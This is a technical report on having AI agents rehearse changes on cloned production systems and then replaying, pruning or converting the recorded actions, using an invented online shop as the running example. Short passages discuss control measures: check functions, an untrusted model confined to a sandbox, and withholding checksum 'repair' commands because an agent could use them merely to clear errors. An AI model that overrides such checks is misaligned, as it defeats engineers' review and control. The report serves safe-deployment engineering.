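# Replaying agent actions from a replica environment onto production systems

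## Rehearsing on a clone and applying the result to production

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or changing a database, and other software carries them out. Some agents act directly on production, the live system with real users and data, where a wrong command affects customers immediately. One precaution is to let the agent experiment on a clone, which is a separate copy of all or part of production. Engineers review what the agent did there, and if they approve, the change goes to production.

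In a rehearsal, the agent carries out the change on the clone. The trace is the record of its actions and the responses they received, and a replay carries out the recorded actions on production. Most of the difficulty is in the replay, which still takes care even though copying a system has become fast and cheap.

An invented online shop will serve as the example throughout. On Monday an agent receives a clone of the shop's systems and a request to make orders sortable by region. Working on the clone, it

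1. creates a storage bucket (a container for files at a cloud provider) and receives the bucket's identifier;
2. adds a "region" column to the orders table, which has 40 million rows;
3. fills the column from the customers' addresses, writing "unknown" where an address matches no region;
4. forbids empty values in the column;
5. registers a webhook, an address that the payment provider calls when something happens to a payment, with a secret that proves the calls are genuine;
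6. emails a 5-euro credit to the 312 customers whose address it could not resolve.

The shop's tests pass on the clone. The engineers have other work, and their approval comes on Wednesday.

### From the copy to the live system

The workflow consists of copying production, experimenting on the copy, recording and reviewing the change, applying it to production, and checking the result. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, documents a version that takes a few commands. The user creates a branch, Neon's term for a cloned database, and runs the change there. If the change works, the user applies it to production. If it breaks something, the user deletes the branch and starts again.

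An agent may repeat that loop several times. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for databases that agents clone heavily, gives the example of an agent adding a loyalty tier to a customer table. The agent makes a clone and adds the column, then clones that clone and fills the column from payment histories. Test queries show almost every customer in the lowest tier, so the agent clones the first clone again, fills the column using different thresholds, and passes the tests. Only part of this work should reach production, but a raw trace of the session would also include the bad thresholds.

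Recording adds little time to an agent's run. Chawla and Koul (2026) measured a median of 23 millionths of a second per step with *Chronicle*, a tool that stores the input and output of each step an agent takes.

*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a system from Cisco and the telecoms operator Swisscom, shows how the review can work for computer networks. It starts from the routine that operators already follow by hand, in which a board reviews the intended change and the test plan, engineers build and test the change, and the board reviews the results before anything goes live. Aether's agents read the change request, work out which devices it affects, write the test plan and run the tests on a copy of the network. A person still decides whether to deploy. The change itself comes from a person or other automation, so Aether's agents only test it, whereas the shop's agent both writes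 and tests its changes.

Refreshing a clone from production is easier than applying a clone's changes to production. In Lakebase, a database service from Databricks, a "reset" instantly refreshes a clone from production, but it works only in that direction, according to Databricks' *Branches*. To move a change the other way, the user has to run it against production with ordinary migration tools, the programs that alter a database's structure. This restriction makes sense because production can keep receiving writes while someone builds a new version on a clone, as Neon points out, and copying the clone back over production would erase those writes, including any new orders.

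Some databases can merge two diverged copies. Of the production systems Ang and colleagues compared, they credit only Dolt, which is modeled on the version-control program Git, with full support for both comparing and merging. In their benchmark, all clones descend from one starting state and nobody else uses the database in the meantime, so it leaves out the shop's main problem.

Production still has to be checked after the result is applied, because passing tests on the clone doesn't show that production works. For the shop, this would include counting orders that have no region and checking whether the payment provider's calls arrive.

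### What a clone is made of

Making a full copy of a database takes time proportional to its size and doubles the storage needed. Most fast methods use copy-on-write, which postpones copying until something changes. Suppose production stores its data in blocks A, B and C. A new clone contains only pointers to those blocks. When the agent changes something in B in the clone, the system writes a new block for the clone and leaves production's B alone, while A and C stay shared. The time to create a clone therefore doesn't depend on the amount of data, and a Neon demonstration produces a usable copy of a database of more than a terabyte in one second. The clone also runs on its own processors, so filling in 40 million regions on it need not slow the shop down.

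The designs are slow at different operations. In April 2026, Ang and colleagues found that Neon reads and writes data on a clone with almost no slowdown, but takes 25 times as long as Dolt to create a clone and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became between 5 and 4,000 times slower as clones and changes accumulated. None of the six systems they tested finished all five workloads within two hours. By September, *Git4Data* (2026), which describes a database with built-in version control, reported results for the workload that neither Neon nor Dolt could handle, in which 1,000 agents fork the database at the same time, each splitting off a clone that starts from the database's current state. Each fork added negligible overhead, and performance was limited instead by the processors and disks that the agents shared. A team that only occasionally needs a single clone is far from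 these limits.

Production includes running programs as well as databases. These programs often run in containers, which package a program with its files and isolate it from others on the same machine. Cloning a running program used to mean saving its memory to disk and loading it into a newly started copy. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Nvidia, applies copy-on-write to the memory as well. At the moment of the fork, the system marks every 4-kilobyte page of memory as read-only for the hardware. The first attempt to write to a page causes a fault. The system catches it, copies that page, and lets the write go ahead on the copy. This requires no changes to the program and no administrator rights on the machine.

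In a test of this approach on a chip-design program with several gigabytes in memory, the time to clone a session fell from 86.5 seconds to 1.03, and from 185.7 seconds to 3.0 on a larger design. Six copies of the smaller session initially used 7.5 gigabytes instead of 25.1, and 12.2 instead of 27.9 after they diverged.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) is faster still, though it does a slightly different job. It lets agents undo any step while searching for a fix to a piece of software. On average, only 12.2% of a program's memory and about 0.005% of its files change from one step to the next, so *DeltaBox* saves only those changes. Its sandbox (an enclosed environment for running an agent's commands) runs inside a small virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds, during which the agent is waiting for its language model anyway,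 and returning to a saved state takes 1.86 milliseconds. E2B, a widely used alternative that copies changes at the level of the whole virtual machine, needed about 425 milliseconds to return to a saved state.

These figures come from chip-design tools and code repositories, and neither study involved cloning a company's whole production system. To do that, the shop would have to combine a database branch with several forked containers, all taken at the same moment. If the database copy dates from 9:00 and the containers from 9:05, the clone is in a state that the shop's production system was never in.

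Networks need another approach because most of what matters in them is the behaviour of many separate devices. Auge and colleagues describe four options. A mathematical model of the forwarding rules scales to large networks, but it covers only packet routing, not actual traffic. Simulation adds traffic patterns. Emulation runs the manufacturers' own router software in containers or virtual machines, so it can reveal quirks particular to one vendor, but it needs much more computing power. A duplicate built from physical equipment is the most faithful option but the least practical. Aether combines such tools with a network map that is updated regularly with measurements from production. Its first version covers models and simulation.

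### What stays outside the clone

Nobody can fork the payment provider or the mail servers that would carry the shop's 312 messages, because they belong to other companies. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that a payment or sent message often has no literal undo because the agent does not own what it has changed. Forking sandboxes have the same limit. DeltaBox, for example, restores only what is inside the sandbox. According to Dong and colleagues, harmless requests such as package downloads can be sent again after a rollback, but a write to a remote database needs help from the remote service.

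A clone can include a remote service if that service supports cloning. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that manages the state of an agent's environment, lets an agent fork its local files and programs freely. The agent can fork remote data only if the service offers branches, as Neon and Dolt do. Otherwise, Planarian cuts the new clone off from the service entirely, so that two lines of experiment cannot interfere with each other.

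In practice, a rehearsal uses stand-ins at these edges. In the invented shop, the agent created its bucket in a separate test account, registered the webhook with the payment provider's test service, and sent its emails to a program that stores messages without delivering them. The rehearsal is therefore stronger evidence for some steps than for others. It tested the new column on 40 million real rows, but it delivered no emails, so the engineers learned little on Monday about how customers or a real mail server will respond.

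### Replay for debugging, and acting live with undo

In debugging, "replay" usually means reproducing a past run to understand it or test a repair, rather than applying rehearsed actions to production. Chawla and Koul built Chronicle for this kind of debugging. In a full replay, every call the agent made to its model or tools gets the recorded answer back, so the model never runs and nothing outside changes. Engineers can also run one component live, with new code, and take the rest from the record. One of the six test incidents involves a trading tool that sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000 worth. With a cap added to the tool, the replayed order no longer went through. Chawla and Koul advise pointing the live component at a sandbox if it can do damage.

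Replaying a run onto production reuses only the recorded actions; the responses are new, and the effects are real. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to record how agents reach their conclusions, uses "replay" both for this and for replay that uses only recorded results. Its "narrate" mode is a read-only walk through a past run, and its "mock" mode feeds the recorded tool results to a different model. Its "live" mode carries out the original plan again on live systems, with the warning that the results will differ because the world has changed.

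In the other neighbouring practice, the agent acts directly on production, without a clone, and reverses whatever goes wrong. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool use, describes one such system, STRATUS. Its undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and can revert them, and a severity score determines whether each batch is kept. Planarian can work this way too. When an agent changes a remote database, a program between the two saves the rows about to change, then records which rows the change touched, all in one transaction. To undo changes, it restores the old rows and deletes the added ones, starting with the newest change. It refuses any request it cannot reverse. On 50 database tasks, Guo and colleagues measured 3% extra running time.

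That overhead is low, and with undo the agent works directly on the production system, so there is no copy that could differ from it. But Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see. That assumption fails for a shop, whose customers change data throughout the day. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly: the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Even then, undoing can destroy other people's work. In the paper's file tests, putting back the saved copy restored the original text but erased whatever another writer had added since. Dropping a table that the agent had created could also delete a row someone else had added, and leave the database looking untouched.

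The credit emails fail the third condition as soon as a customer reads one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) handles such cases by sorting actions in advance and requiring explicit authorisation for any that no later action can offset. In a draft registry of 536 agent tools, Waghmare and Sufi placed 115 in the least recoverable of five classes, which is more than half of the tools that do anything beyond reading. Rehearsal is the better method for actions like these, because the mistakes happen on the clone, where no outsider sees them. The two methods also work well together, since a rehearsed change can still go wrong on production and the engineers will then want a way to undo it.

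### Monday's trace on Wednesday

When approval comes, the shop has a trace of six actions that worked on a copy two days earlier. It has to answer three questions before replaying them on production.

Has production changed since the copy? Customers have gone on ordering, and a colleague may have altered the orders table.

If the connection fails just after the emails go out, software that retries the step would send them again and give away another 1,560 euros.

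Some of the recorded values belong only to the clone. The bucket's identifier came from a test account, and the payment provider's live service has no record of the webhook's secret.

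## Replaying a recorded sequence of actions

The most direct way to apply Monday's work is literal replay, which means repeating the trace's actions on production in the same order and with the same arguments (the values given with a command, such as a table's name or an email's recipients). The replay software makes no decisions, except that it may stop when a command fails.

During the recorded run, the agent read each response before choosing its next action. A literal replay is fast because it repeats those actions without reading the responses. *AppCopilot* (2025) describes a mobile phone agent with such a mode for tasks it has done before. The agent skips perception, planning and decision-making, and runs the recorded actions strictly in their original order. In a preliminary evaluation, this reduced the time taken by 40% to 60% in apps whose layout stayed the same.

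The meaning of "the same arguments" depends on how the trace recorded them. If the trace of the credit emails contains a list of 312 addresses, a replay on Wednesday emails those 312 people, including anyone who corrected their details on Tuesday. If it contains a query for all customers without a region, the replay may email 305 people or 330. The list is closer to what the engineers saw when they approved the change, while the query better reflects what the agent was trying to do.

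### What the trace has to contain

A list of commands is enough to run a literal replay, but not to judge whether the replay still makes sense. For that, the trace also has to list the facts that each step relied on, alongside the responses. Four of the shop's steps might look like this:

| Step | Arguments | Response on the clone | Facts the step relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Add the column | table "orders", column "region", type text | success | no column of that name existed |
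| 3. Fill the column | the text of the fill command | 40 million rows changed | every order belongs to a customer with an address on file |
| 4. Forbid empty values | table "orders", column "region" | success | every order had a region, and no program was adding orders without one |
| 6. Email the credits | 312 recipients, the message, 5 euros | 312 messages stored | these customers had not already received the credit |

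The last column is the hardest to fill in because the agent may never have checked those facts. Nobody was placing orders on the clone, so no order could arrive without a region, and step 4 worked without the agent having to consider that case.

*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly complete recording for agents that operate desktop programs by mouse and keyboard. For each action, the system stores screenshots from before and after, the timing, any error, and a small picture of the button or menu the agent clicked. The picture matters because a screen position is only valid for one window size. Each saved procedure also lists its preconditions, its expected effects, and the typed values that may differ next time.

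They ran 159 benchmark tasks twice, with a lower screen resolution the second time. OpenAI's Codex agent completed 145 of them from the recordings, and the median time fell from about 4.5 minutes to about 2. When picture matching failed to find a button, a model could help. Apart from the resolution, the second run began from the same prepared state as the first, so the result applies to repeating a task under known conditions. In a separate test on saved screenshots, the system's check on the starting screen accepted 11 of the 50 screens it should have rejected because they didn't fit the recording.

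### Cutting failed and exploratory steps

The shop's list of six steps is already a summary. Step 3 alone might have taken the agent six commands:

1. read 20 addresses to see what they look like;
2. install a database extension that strips accents, so that "Orléans" matches "Orleans";
3. load a list of cities and their regions;
4. fill the column from billing addresses, after which a test shows many orders in the wrong region;
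5. empty the column again;
6. fill every empty row from delivery addresses, using the city list and the accent-stripping function.

The step that read the addresses can go because it changed nothing. The step that filled the column from billing addresses can also go, because it was a mistake and repeating it on production would rewrite 40 million rows only to erase the changes. But the steps between the reading and the final fill also added the accent-stripping function and the city list, which the final fill needs. It would fail on production if an editor deleted all of those steps as one abandoned attempt.

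That failure at least produces an error message, but others do not. If the editor keeps the billing-address fill but deletes the command that emptied the column, the final fill finds no empty rows and finishes successfully without changing anything. The shop is left with the wrong regions, and the log shows no errors.

The general rule is to keep a step if it produces something that a later necessary step uses. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Success Leaves Detours*, turn this into a procedure that works backward from the result. It starts with a set R of facts that must hold at the end. Moving back through the trace, it keeps any action whose effects include a fact in R. It then removes those effects from R and adds the action's own prerequisites:

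R ← (R \ effects of the action) ∪ prerequisites of the action

One example is a text game in which the player opens a gate. Walking south and then north again contributes nothing, so those steps are removed from the sequence. Asking a technician, searching a desk and taking a code all stay, although none of them earned points.

For the shop, the procedure keeps the extension and the city list and drops the billing-address fill. It also keeps the command that empties the column, because that command produced the empty rows the final fill needs, even though the column would already be empty on production. The procedure finds which action produced a fact in the trace, but it doesn't check whether the fact would have been true without that action.

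It also has to know the prerequisites. Chen and colleagues estimate them by comparing many attempts at the same action:

score(fact, action) = P(success, if the fact was observed beforehand) − P(success, if it was not)

A high score makes the fact a candidate prerequisite, provided there are enough attempts of both kinds. The shop has only one rehearsal, in which the final fill ran once and succeeded, so there is nothing to compare. With so little evidence, the method deletes only actions that changed nothing and obvious back-and-forth movements. The results are modest even with several attempts to learn from. In text adventures, backward pruning raised the average score over the last three of ten attempts from 0.41 to 0.49 of the maximum, but only about 31% of the attempts to follow an extracted procedure reached its goal. These tests used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and a stronger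 model might do better.

Zhao and colleagues instead use a language model to remove unnecessary steps. The model may drop exploratory clicks, failed actions and corrections that the agent later undid. It must keep steps that prepare for later ones, even if they look unrelated to the task, such as closing a sign-in prompt. It must also treat a step as possibly necessary if the screen changed right after it. It may not rewrite or reorder steps, and it must explain every deletion. This removed about 30% of the exploratory steps. *WebClipper* (2026) prunes the traces of web agents by mapping which actions supplied information for the final answer. To guard against unstable judgments, it repeats the analysis three times and accepts a result only if at least two runs agree.

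No matter who prunes the sequence, nobody has run the result before, so the shop should run it from the beginning on a fresh clone. Monday's clone already has the extension installed, so a script that omits that step would still pass there.

### AgentRR

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more complete designs for reusing an agent's recorded actions, a system called AgentRR ("Agent Record & Replay"). The paper uses "replay" more loosely than this report does, to mean using a recording to guide a later task that resembles the first but may differ in its details.

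In the record phase, the system logs the actions of a person or an agent together with the state of the environment at each step. Storing the whole state would be too much, so Feng and colleagues advise recording in detail whatever affects the current action and the rest only roughly. In the summary phase, the system compares several traces of the same task and turns what they have in common into an "experience", leaving the differences to be resolved during replay. In the replay phase, an agent picks a suitable experience and follows it.

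Experiences come in two levels. A low-level experience is a precise series of clicks or calls to other software, with a few variables. It runs quickly but needs an environment very close to the original. A high-level experience describes the procedure without tying it to a particular screen or program, and a model must work out the concrete actions each time. For the shop, the low-level version would be the exact database commands. The high-level version might be "give every order a region based on where it was delivered, then make the region required". AgentRR is designed to use the lowest level that still succeeds most reliably.

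Because a model may fill in the details wrongly, the summary phase also produces check functions, which can block an action during the replay. They verify four kinds of condition, shown here with examples from the shop:

- Execution flow: the agent stays on permitted paths. Feng and colleagues' example is that it can't make a payment before the user confirms. In the shop, no credit emails could go out before an engineer has looked at the recipients.
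- State preconditions: whatever an action depends on is in place. Before step 4, every order has a region.
- Data and parameters: the values fit the task. Each credit is 5 euros.
- Safety invariants: certain limits hold throughout, particularly in loops. The emailing loop stops after 312 messages.

A check can be ordinary code or a written description that a second model applies. Users have to be able to trust the checks even when they don't trust the agent, so Feng and colleagues want checks that are much smaller than the agent's model and that people can audit. I expect code to be safer for the shop's four examples, since each needs only a count or a comparison.

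One proposed use resembles the shop's situation. An untrusted model, perhaps running on somebody else's cloud, explores a task in a sandbox until it finds a solution. A small agent in a trusted environment then replays that solution on the real system, so that only vetted actions occur there. This limits what the exploring model can do to production, but a vetted action can still have a different effect there than in the sandbox.

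The design has to balance exactness against adaptability. A very concrete experience fails after a slight change in the environment, while a very abstract one may lead the replaying model to get the details wrong. Feng and colleagues lean toward caution and limit their prototype to repetitive tasks such as web forms, hotel bookings and online purchases. In their form-filling example, the check function blocks filling in the "date" field after the "gate" field, although the form would allow it, because no recorded trace used that order. The shop would have the same difficulty with only one trace, which would not show whether a step's position was required. The column must exist before the fill, but the bucket could come at any point.

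That web form is also the only case study. Feng and colleagues report no success rates and no tests on anything like a production system. They leave open how to tell whether a recording is complete, how a replay should handle unexpected changes, and which tasks suit the method. Converting traces into scripts sometimes fails, and even established tools can't replay recorded web sessions with full reliability.

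Later work has mostly used the idea to make phone agents faster. *MobiAgent* (2025) includes AgentRR as an acceleration layer. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes a version of it that checks each stored action before running it and has a model replan the remaining steps if a check fails. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of Android tasks, 82.0% to 87.5% of execution reused recorded material and runs were 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* is further from literal replay. Codex watches a person demonstrate a task, drafts instructions, and uses them as context the next time.

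Making a new plan is reasonable when the worst outcome is a badly filled form. On the shop's production database, a new plan would mean running commands that no engineer has reviewed, so a failed check there should stop the replay.

### Migration scripts

Database engineers have used a stricter form of replay for more than twenty years. In a conversation published by Thoughtworks, the programmer Martin Fowler says that his article with Pramod Sadalage on how to change a database's design in small steps dates from early 2003. Engineers usually write each change as a separate script, called a migration. They run the same scripts in the same order on every copy of the database, from a developer's laptop to production.

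Flyway, a migration tool from Redgate, gives each script a version number and a description, as in "V041__add_order_region.sql". According to Redgate's *Versioned migrations*, Flyway applies the scripts in numerical order, each exactly once. A history table in the database records which scripts ran, when, who ran them and whether they succeeded. When asked to update production, Flyway compares this table with the folder of scripts and runs any that the table doesn't list. The table alone doesn't settle what happens when a script fails halfway.

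The table also stores a checksum for each script, a short number computed from the script's text that changes if the text is edited. Before running anything new, Flyway checks that no applied script has disappeared or changed and that nobody has inserted a new one among the old, according to Redgate's *Flyway's Validate Command Explained Simply*. Order matters because a later script may depend on an earlier one. Redgate's *Flyway schema history table* warns that after an out-of-order run, repeating the whole history "might produce different results". Liquibase, a competing tool, halts when a script has changed since it ran because, according to Liquibase's *What is a Changeset checksum?*, the database may no longer be in the state the scripts assume.

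This protection doesn't catch edits made between a rehearsal on a clone and the first run on production. If script V042 runs on the clone on Monday and a colleague edits it on Tuesday, Flyway will run the edited version on production on Wednesday without reporting an error, because production has never run V042 and its history table has no checksum to compare. The clone's history table does have Monday's checksum, so validating the script against the clone just before the replay would reveal the edit, as long as nobody has deleted or reset the clone.

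Both tools also let users override a mismatch. Flyway's "repair" command updates the history table to match edited scripts, and Liquibase can clear all its stored checksums and compute new ones. These commands are useful after a deliberate edit, but an agent could also use them just to clear an error message, so it's sensible to withhold them from it. A checksum also covers only the text of a script, so it can't detect a change that a colleague makes to the orders table by hand, and the history table has no entry for that change either.

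### Steps 2 to 4 as scripts

After pruning, the database part of the shop's trace fits into three scripts, written here for PostgreSQL:

```sql
-- V041__add_order_region.sql
CREATE EXTENSION unaccent;
CREATE TABLE city_regions (city text PRIMARY KEY, region text NOT NULL);
-- (commands that load the list of cities go here)
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN region text;

-- V042__fill_order_region.sql
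UPDATE orders SET region = COALESCE(
  (SELECT r.region
   FROM customers c
   JOIN city_regions r ON r.city = lower(unaccent(c.delivery_city))
   WHERE c.id = orders.customer_id),
  'unknown')
WHERE region IS NULL;

-- V043__require_order_region.sql
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN region SET NOT NULL;
```

The second script looks up each customer's city and writes "unknown" if there is no match. Because it applies a rule rather than a list of 40 million values, it also works for orders that arrived on Tuesday.

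On the clone, all three scripts run back to back and succeed. On production, the same sequence can go wrong because the program that takes orders was written before the column existed and leaves the region empty. If an order arrives between the fill and V043, V043 fails. Otherwise, V043 succeeds and the database then rejects every new order until someone intervenes.

The standard remedy is expand-and-contract, also called parallel change. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk. Engineers first add the new structure without disturbing the old one, then run old and new programs side by side while the data moves over. They remove the old structure only when nothing depends on it. Liquibase's *expand contract pattern* recommends a separate script for each phase, so that a team can deploy and verify them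 independently. Hodgson (2023) points out in *Expand/Contract* that the alternative, changing the database and the programs at the same moment, requires downtime and is impossible when some of the programs are on other people's phones.

The shop isn't removing anything, but V043 plays the same part as a removal, since it is the step that the old program can't tolerate. The safe order is:

1. Run V041. The old program keeps working, because the column may be empty.
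2. Deploy a new version of the program that writes a region with every order.
3. Once the last copy of the old version has stopped, run V042 and count the orders that still have no region.
4. If the count is zero, run V043.

Flyway's "target" setting allows this pause by holding back scripts above a chosen number. Microsoft (2026) recommends the same sequence for its own databases: add columns that may be empty, fill and validate them, and only then consider stricter rules. Until V043 runs, the shop can also return to the old program if the new one has problems.

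Tools differ in how finely they divide the work. Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* combines adding the new column and copying the data in one transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. This is convenient for a small table, but with 40 million rows, a long transaction may hold locks that keep customers waiting.

Pruning Monday's trace could not have produced this safe sequence, because pruning only deletes actions. The sequence includes a new program, a wait and a count that never occurred on the clone. An engineer, or an agent told how production differs, has to add them.

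Migration scripts also cover only the database, so the history table has no record of the bucket, the webhook or the emails. For resources like the bucket, engineers more often describe the result they want and let a tool work out the steps.

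## Applying a plan, a target state or the tested component instead

Engineers usually manage buckets, servers and networks with infrastructure as code, which means they describe the resources they want in files and a tool changes the real ones to match. The leading tool is HashiCorp's Terraform, with 62% of the market according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

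Instead of replaying the agent's commands, the shop can use such a tool to apply a plan, a computed list of the changes that would take production from its recorded state to the wanted one. It can also carry over only the target state, a description of how production should end up, and have the tool compute the changes on Wednesday. With promotion, the component that the engineers tested goes into service itself, so nobody has to repeat the change.

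### How Terraform makes a plan

Terraform works from the configuration files that engineers write, a state file in which it records the resources it manages, and the real resources in the cloud. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the real resources to update its records. It then compares the configuration with those records and proposes actions to remove the differences.

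Suppose the shop's configuration specifies three web servers and the state file lists two, but a colleague has since deleted one of them. Terraform detects the deletion when it reads the real resources, so its plan adds two servers instead of one. If the colleague had instead created an extra server by hand, Terraform would not detect it, because it reads only the resources it already manages.

For the shop's bucket, a shortened plan might look like this:

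```
  # aws_s3_bucket.order_files will be created
  + resource "aws_s3_bucket" "order_files" {
      + bucket_prefix = "shop-orders-"
      + force_destroy = false
      + id            = (known after apply)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The reviewer sees every resource that Terraform would create, change or destroy, with the values before and after. Replacements are the entries to check first. Some settings can't be changed on an existing resource, so Terraform destroys the resource and creates a new one. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* includes an example in which a new value for a single key causes a replacement, and the plan marks the line "forces replacement". A replacement that could delete a database on production is easy to miss on a clone, where the tests pass as long as the new resource works.

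Engineers can save the plan to a file and apply it later. Terraform then makes only the changes in the plan, without asking for approval again. The file records the versions of Terraform and its plug-ins, so the same software carries out the plan. It also contains any secrets in readable form. A saved plan can go stale if production changes before anyone applies it.

An unsaved plan is only a preview. HashiCorp advises teams that use previews in code review to check the final plan again before applying it, since other changes may have altered its effect.

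The agent can test the configuration on the clone, and the engineers can then compute a plan against production and approve it. The shop can't apply a plan computed on the clone to production, because that plan would contain the clone's recorded state and identifiers.

### Values known after apply

The plan doesn't include the bucket's identifier because the cloud provider chooses it when it creates the bucket. Terraform prints "(known after apply)" in its place. Anything that depends on the identifier is unknown too, such as a rule that gives the order program access to the bucket.

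Terraform deals with this by planning twice, as HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* explains. For the bucket and its access rule, the sequence is:

1. Terraform plans both resources, with placeholders for the unknown values.
2. The reviewer approves the plan.
3. Terraform creates the bucket and receives its identifier.
4. Terraform plans the access rule again, this time with the identifier, and compares the result with the first plan. Any value that was known the first time must be identical. An unknown value may become anything of the right type, such as any piece of text.
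5. Terraform creates the access rule and checks the result against the second plan in the same way.

A mismatch normally stops the run with an error, although plug-ins built with Terraform's original toolkit are exempt from some of these errors.

So the reviewer has approved little more than the type of an unknown value. This hardly matters for a bucket's identifier. But if the shop writes the access rule as one block of text containing the identifier, the whole block is unknown, and the plan doesn't show who will have access. The reviewer has to read the configuration to find out.

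Unknown values can also make a plan list more changes than Terraform makes. A configuration can look up information, such as the address of an existing server, and use it elsewhere. If an engineer has declared that the lookup depends on a resource that is about to change, Terraform postpones the lookup until it applies the plan. Every resource that uses the result then appears in the plan as a possible change. If the result has not changed, Terraform leaves those resources as they are. In an example from HashiCorp, the plan lists two changes and Terraform makes one. The recommended fix is to remove the explicit declaration and let Terraform infer the dependency. Listing too many changes is safer than listing too few, but reviewers who often see changes that never happen may start to skim.

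A plan can also omit differences. HashiCorp says Terraform detects changes made outside Terraform on a best-effort basis, because it can't read some values back from the cloud and its plug-ins may not cover the newest features. If a colleague changes a setting that Terraform can write but not read, the next plan may not show the change.

### Carrying over only the target state

To use a target state, the shop writes the result of Monday's experiment as a change to the configuration files, and Terraform computes a new plan against production on Wednesday. The reviewer sees a few lines of configuration describing a bucket, which are the same whether the agent succeeded on its first attempt or its fourth, so there are no failed steps to remove.

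Terraform recomputes the entire list of changes for production, so the new plan accounts for whatever has happened since Monday. It can also contain surprises, because it covers everything in the configuration and not just the new bucket. Suppose an engineer enlarged a server by hand during an outage on Tuesday. The configuration still has the old size, so Wednesday's plan will shrink the server again. Interviews by Yang and colleagues with a major cloud provider suggest that such manual changes are routine. Engineers make them to fix urgent problems, tune performance and switch on extra logging. Someone therefore has to read the new plan even if the configuration already has approval.

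Agents already write this kind of configuration. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of changes proposed on GitHub, found that AI agents whose involvement was disclosed create new infrastructure more often than human contributors do. New resources tend to have the most unknown values in a plan.

### Turning recorded cloud calls into configuration

The shop's agent created its bucket with a direct command, so the configuration doesn't mention the bucket yet. Yang and colleagues built a system called NSync for a closely related problem, in which engineers change a live system by hand and the configuration falls behind. Its source is the audit log in which a cloud provider records every change, whichever tool made it. NSync turns the log into new configuration in four stages:

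1. It removes calls that only read information, repeated attempts and details such as timestamps. In the smallest of the five test projects, the average log had 183 calls, of which 9.5 changed anything.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, and notes which resource it affected. The names of the calls can be misleading. On Amazon's cloud, "CreateTags" updates an existing resource, while "RunInstances" creates a new server.
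3. NSync groups the calls by resource and keeps only lasting changes. If someone created a server and then adjusted it five times, one creation remains. Attaching a disk and detaching it again cancel out.
4. An agent edits the configuration. It can't test its edits by applying them, since that would change the live system. Instead, a read-only report lists the resources that still differ from the configuration. The agent edits until none remain, and also reviews its own edits for unnecessary ones.

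This is simpler than pruning a trace backward from the goal, because NSync needs only the state the commands produced and doesn't have to identify which commands were necessary.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases in projects with 47 to 1,930 resources, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They compared NSync with an agent that used the same model but had only general tools for editing files and running commands.

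| Measure | General agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 71% | 97% |

The single-attempt figures are the better guide for the shop. The researchers could use the known answer to pick out a correct attempt among three, but the shop would have to work out which one to trust. Current models would probably do better.

The general agent relied on ordinary Terraform plans, which treat the outdated configuration as correct and propose undoing the manual changes. The agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the old configuration, which would have erased the changes it was supposed to record. NSync's report on remaining differences avoids this. On one project, removing the report lowered accuracy over three attempts from 98% to 60%. The labelling and grouping had no effect on accuracy there, but they reduced the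 text the model had to process by 23%.

The tests were easier in one respect than an agent's rehearsal, because the researchers created each case by deploying an altered Terraform configuration. Terraform could therefore express every change, and the logs didn't contain the mistaken steps an agent takes while working out a solution.

NSync also treats every lasting change as wanted, and Yang and colleagues leave the problem of separating wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. If the shop's agent turned on detailed logging while fixing a problem and didn't turn it off, the logging would end up in the configuration, though a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing it among a few new lines.

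The shop would also be using the method in a way that Yang and colleagues didn't test, by taking the log from the clone and applying the configuration to production. NSync's output includes instructions that link the new configuration to existing resources. The shop would have to remove these, because they point to the bucket in the test account. Terraform would then create a new bucket on production. The shop would also have to replace any other identifier from the clone with a reference to the matching production resource. According to Yang and colleagues, older tools that generate configuration from existing systems often copy raw identifiers into the files instead.

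### What a target state cannot express

A target state describes things that continue to exist, so it doesn't suit the credit emails well. After the mail server delivers a message, Terraform has no resource to compare with the configuration. HashiCorp's *Invoke actions with Terraform* gives similar examples, including restarting a server and triggering a function.

Data repairs are also hard to express as a target state. "Every order has a region" describes the result the shop wants, but an order with the wrong region would also satisfy it. The shop also needs the rule for finding the right region, and script V042 already contains that rule.

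One way to run one-off operations in Terraform is with a provisioner, a script that engineers attach to a resource and that usually runs when Terraform creates the resource. Its effects don't appear in the plan. *Provisioners*, in the documentation for a similar tool, OpenTofu, explains that the tool can't predict them because a provisioner could do anything. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* recommends exhausting all alternatives before using one.

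HashiCorp (2025) added a more orderly option, called actions, in Terraform 1.14. Schmidt (2025), who works on Terraform's core team, presents them as a way to include operations that don't fit the tool's usual model, such as running a shell script. They can also send notifications, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform actions*. Engineers can attach an action to the creation or update of a resource, or run it alone. For an action run alone, HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* describes a plan that contains only that action.

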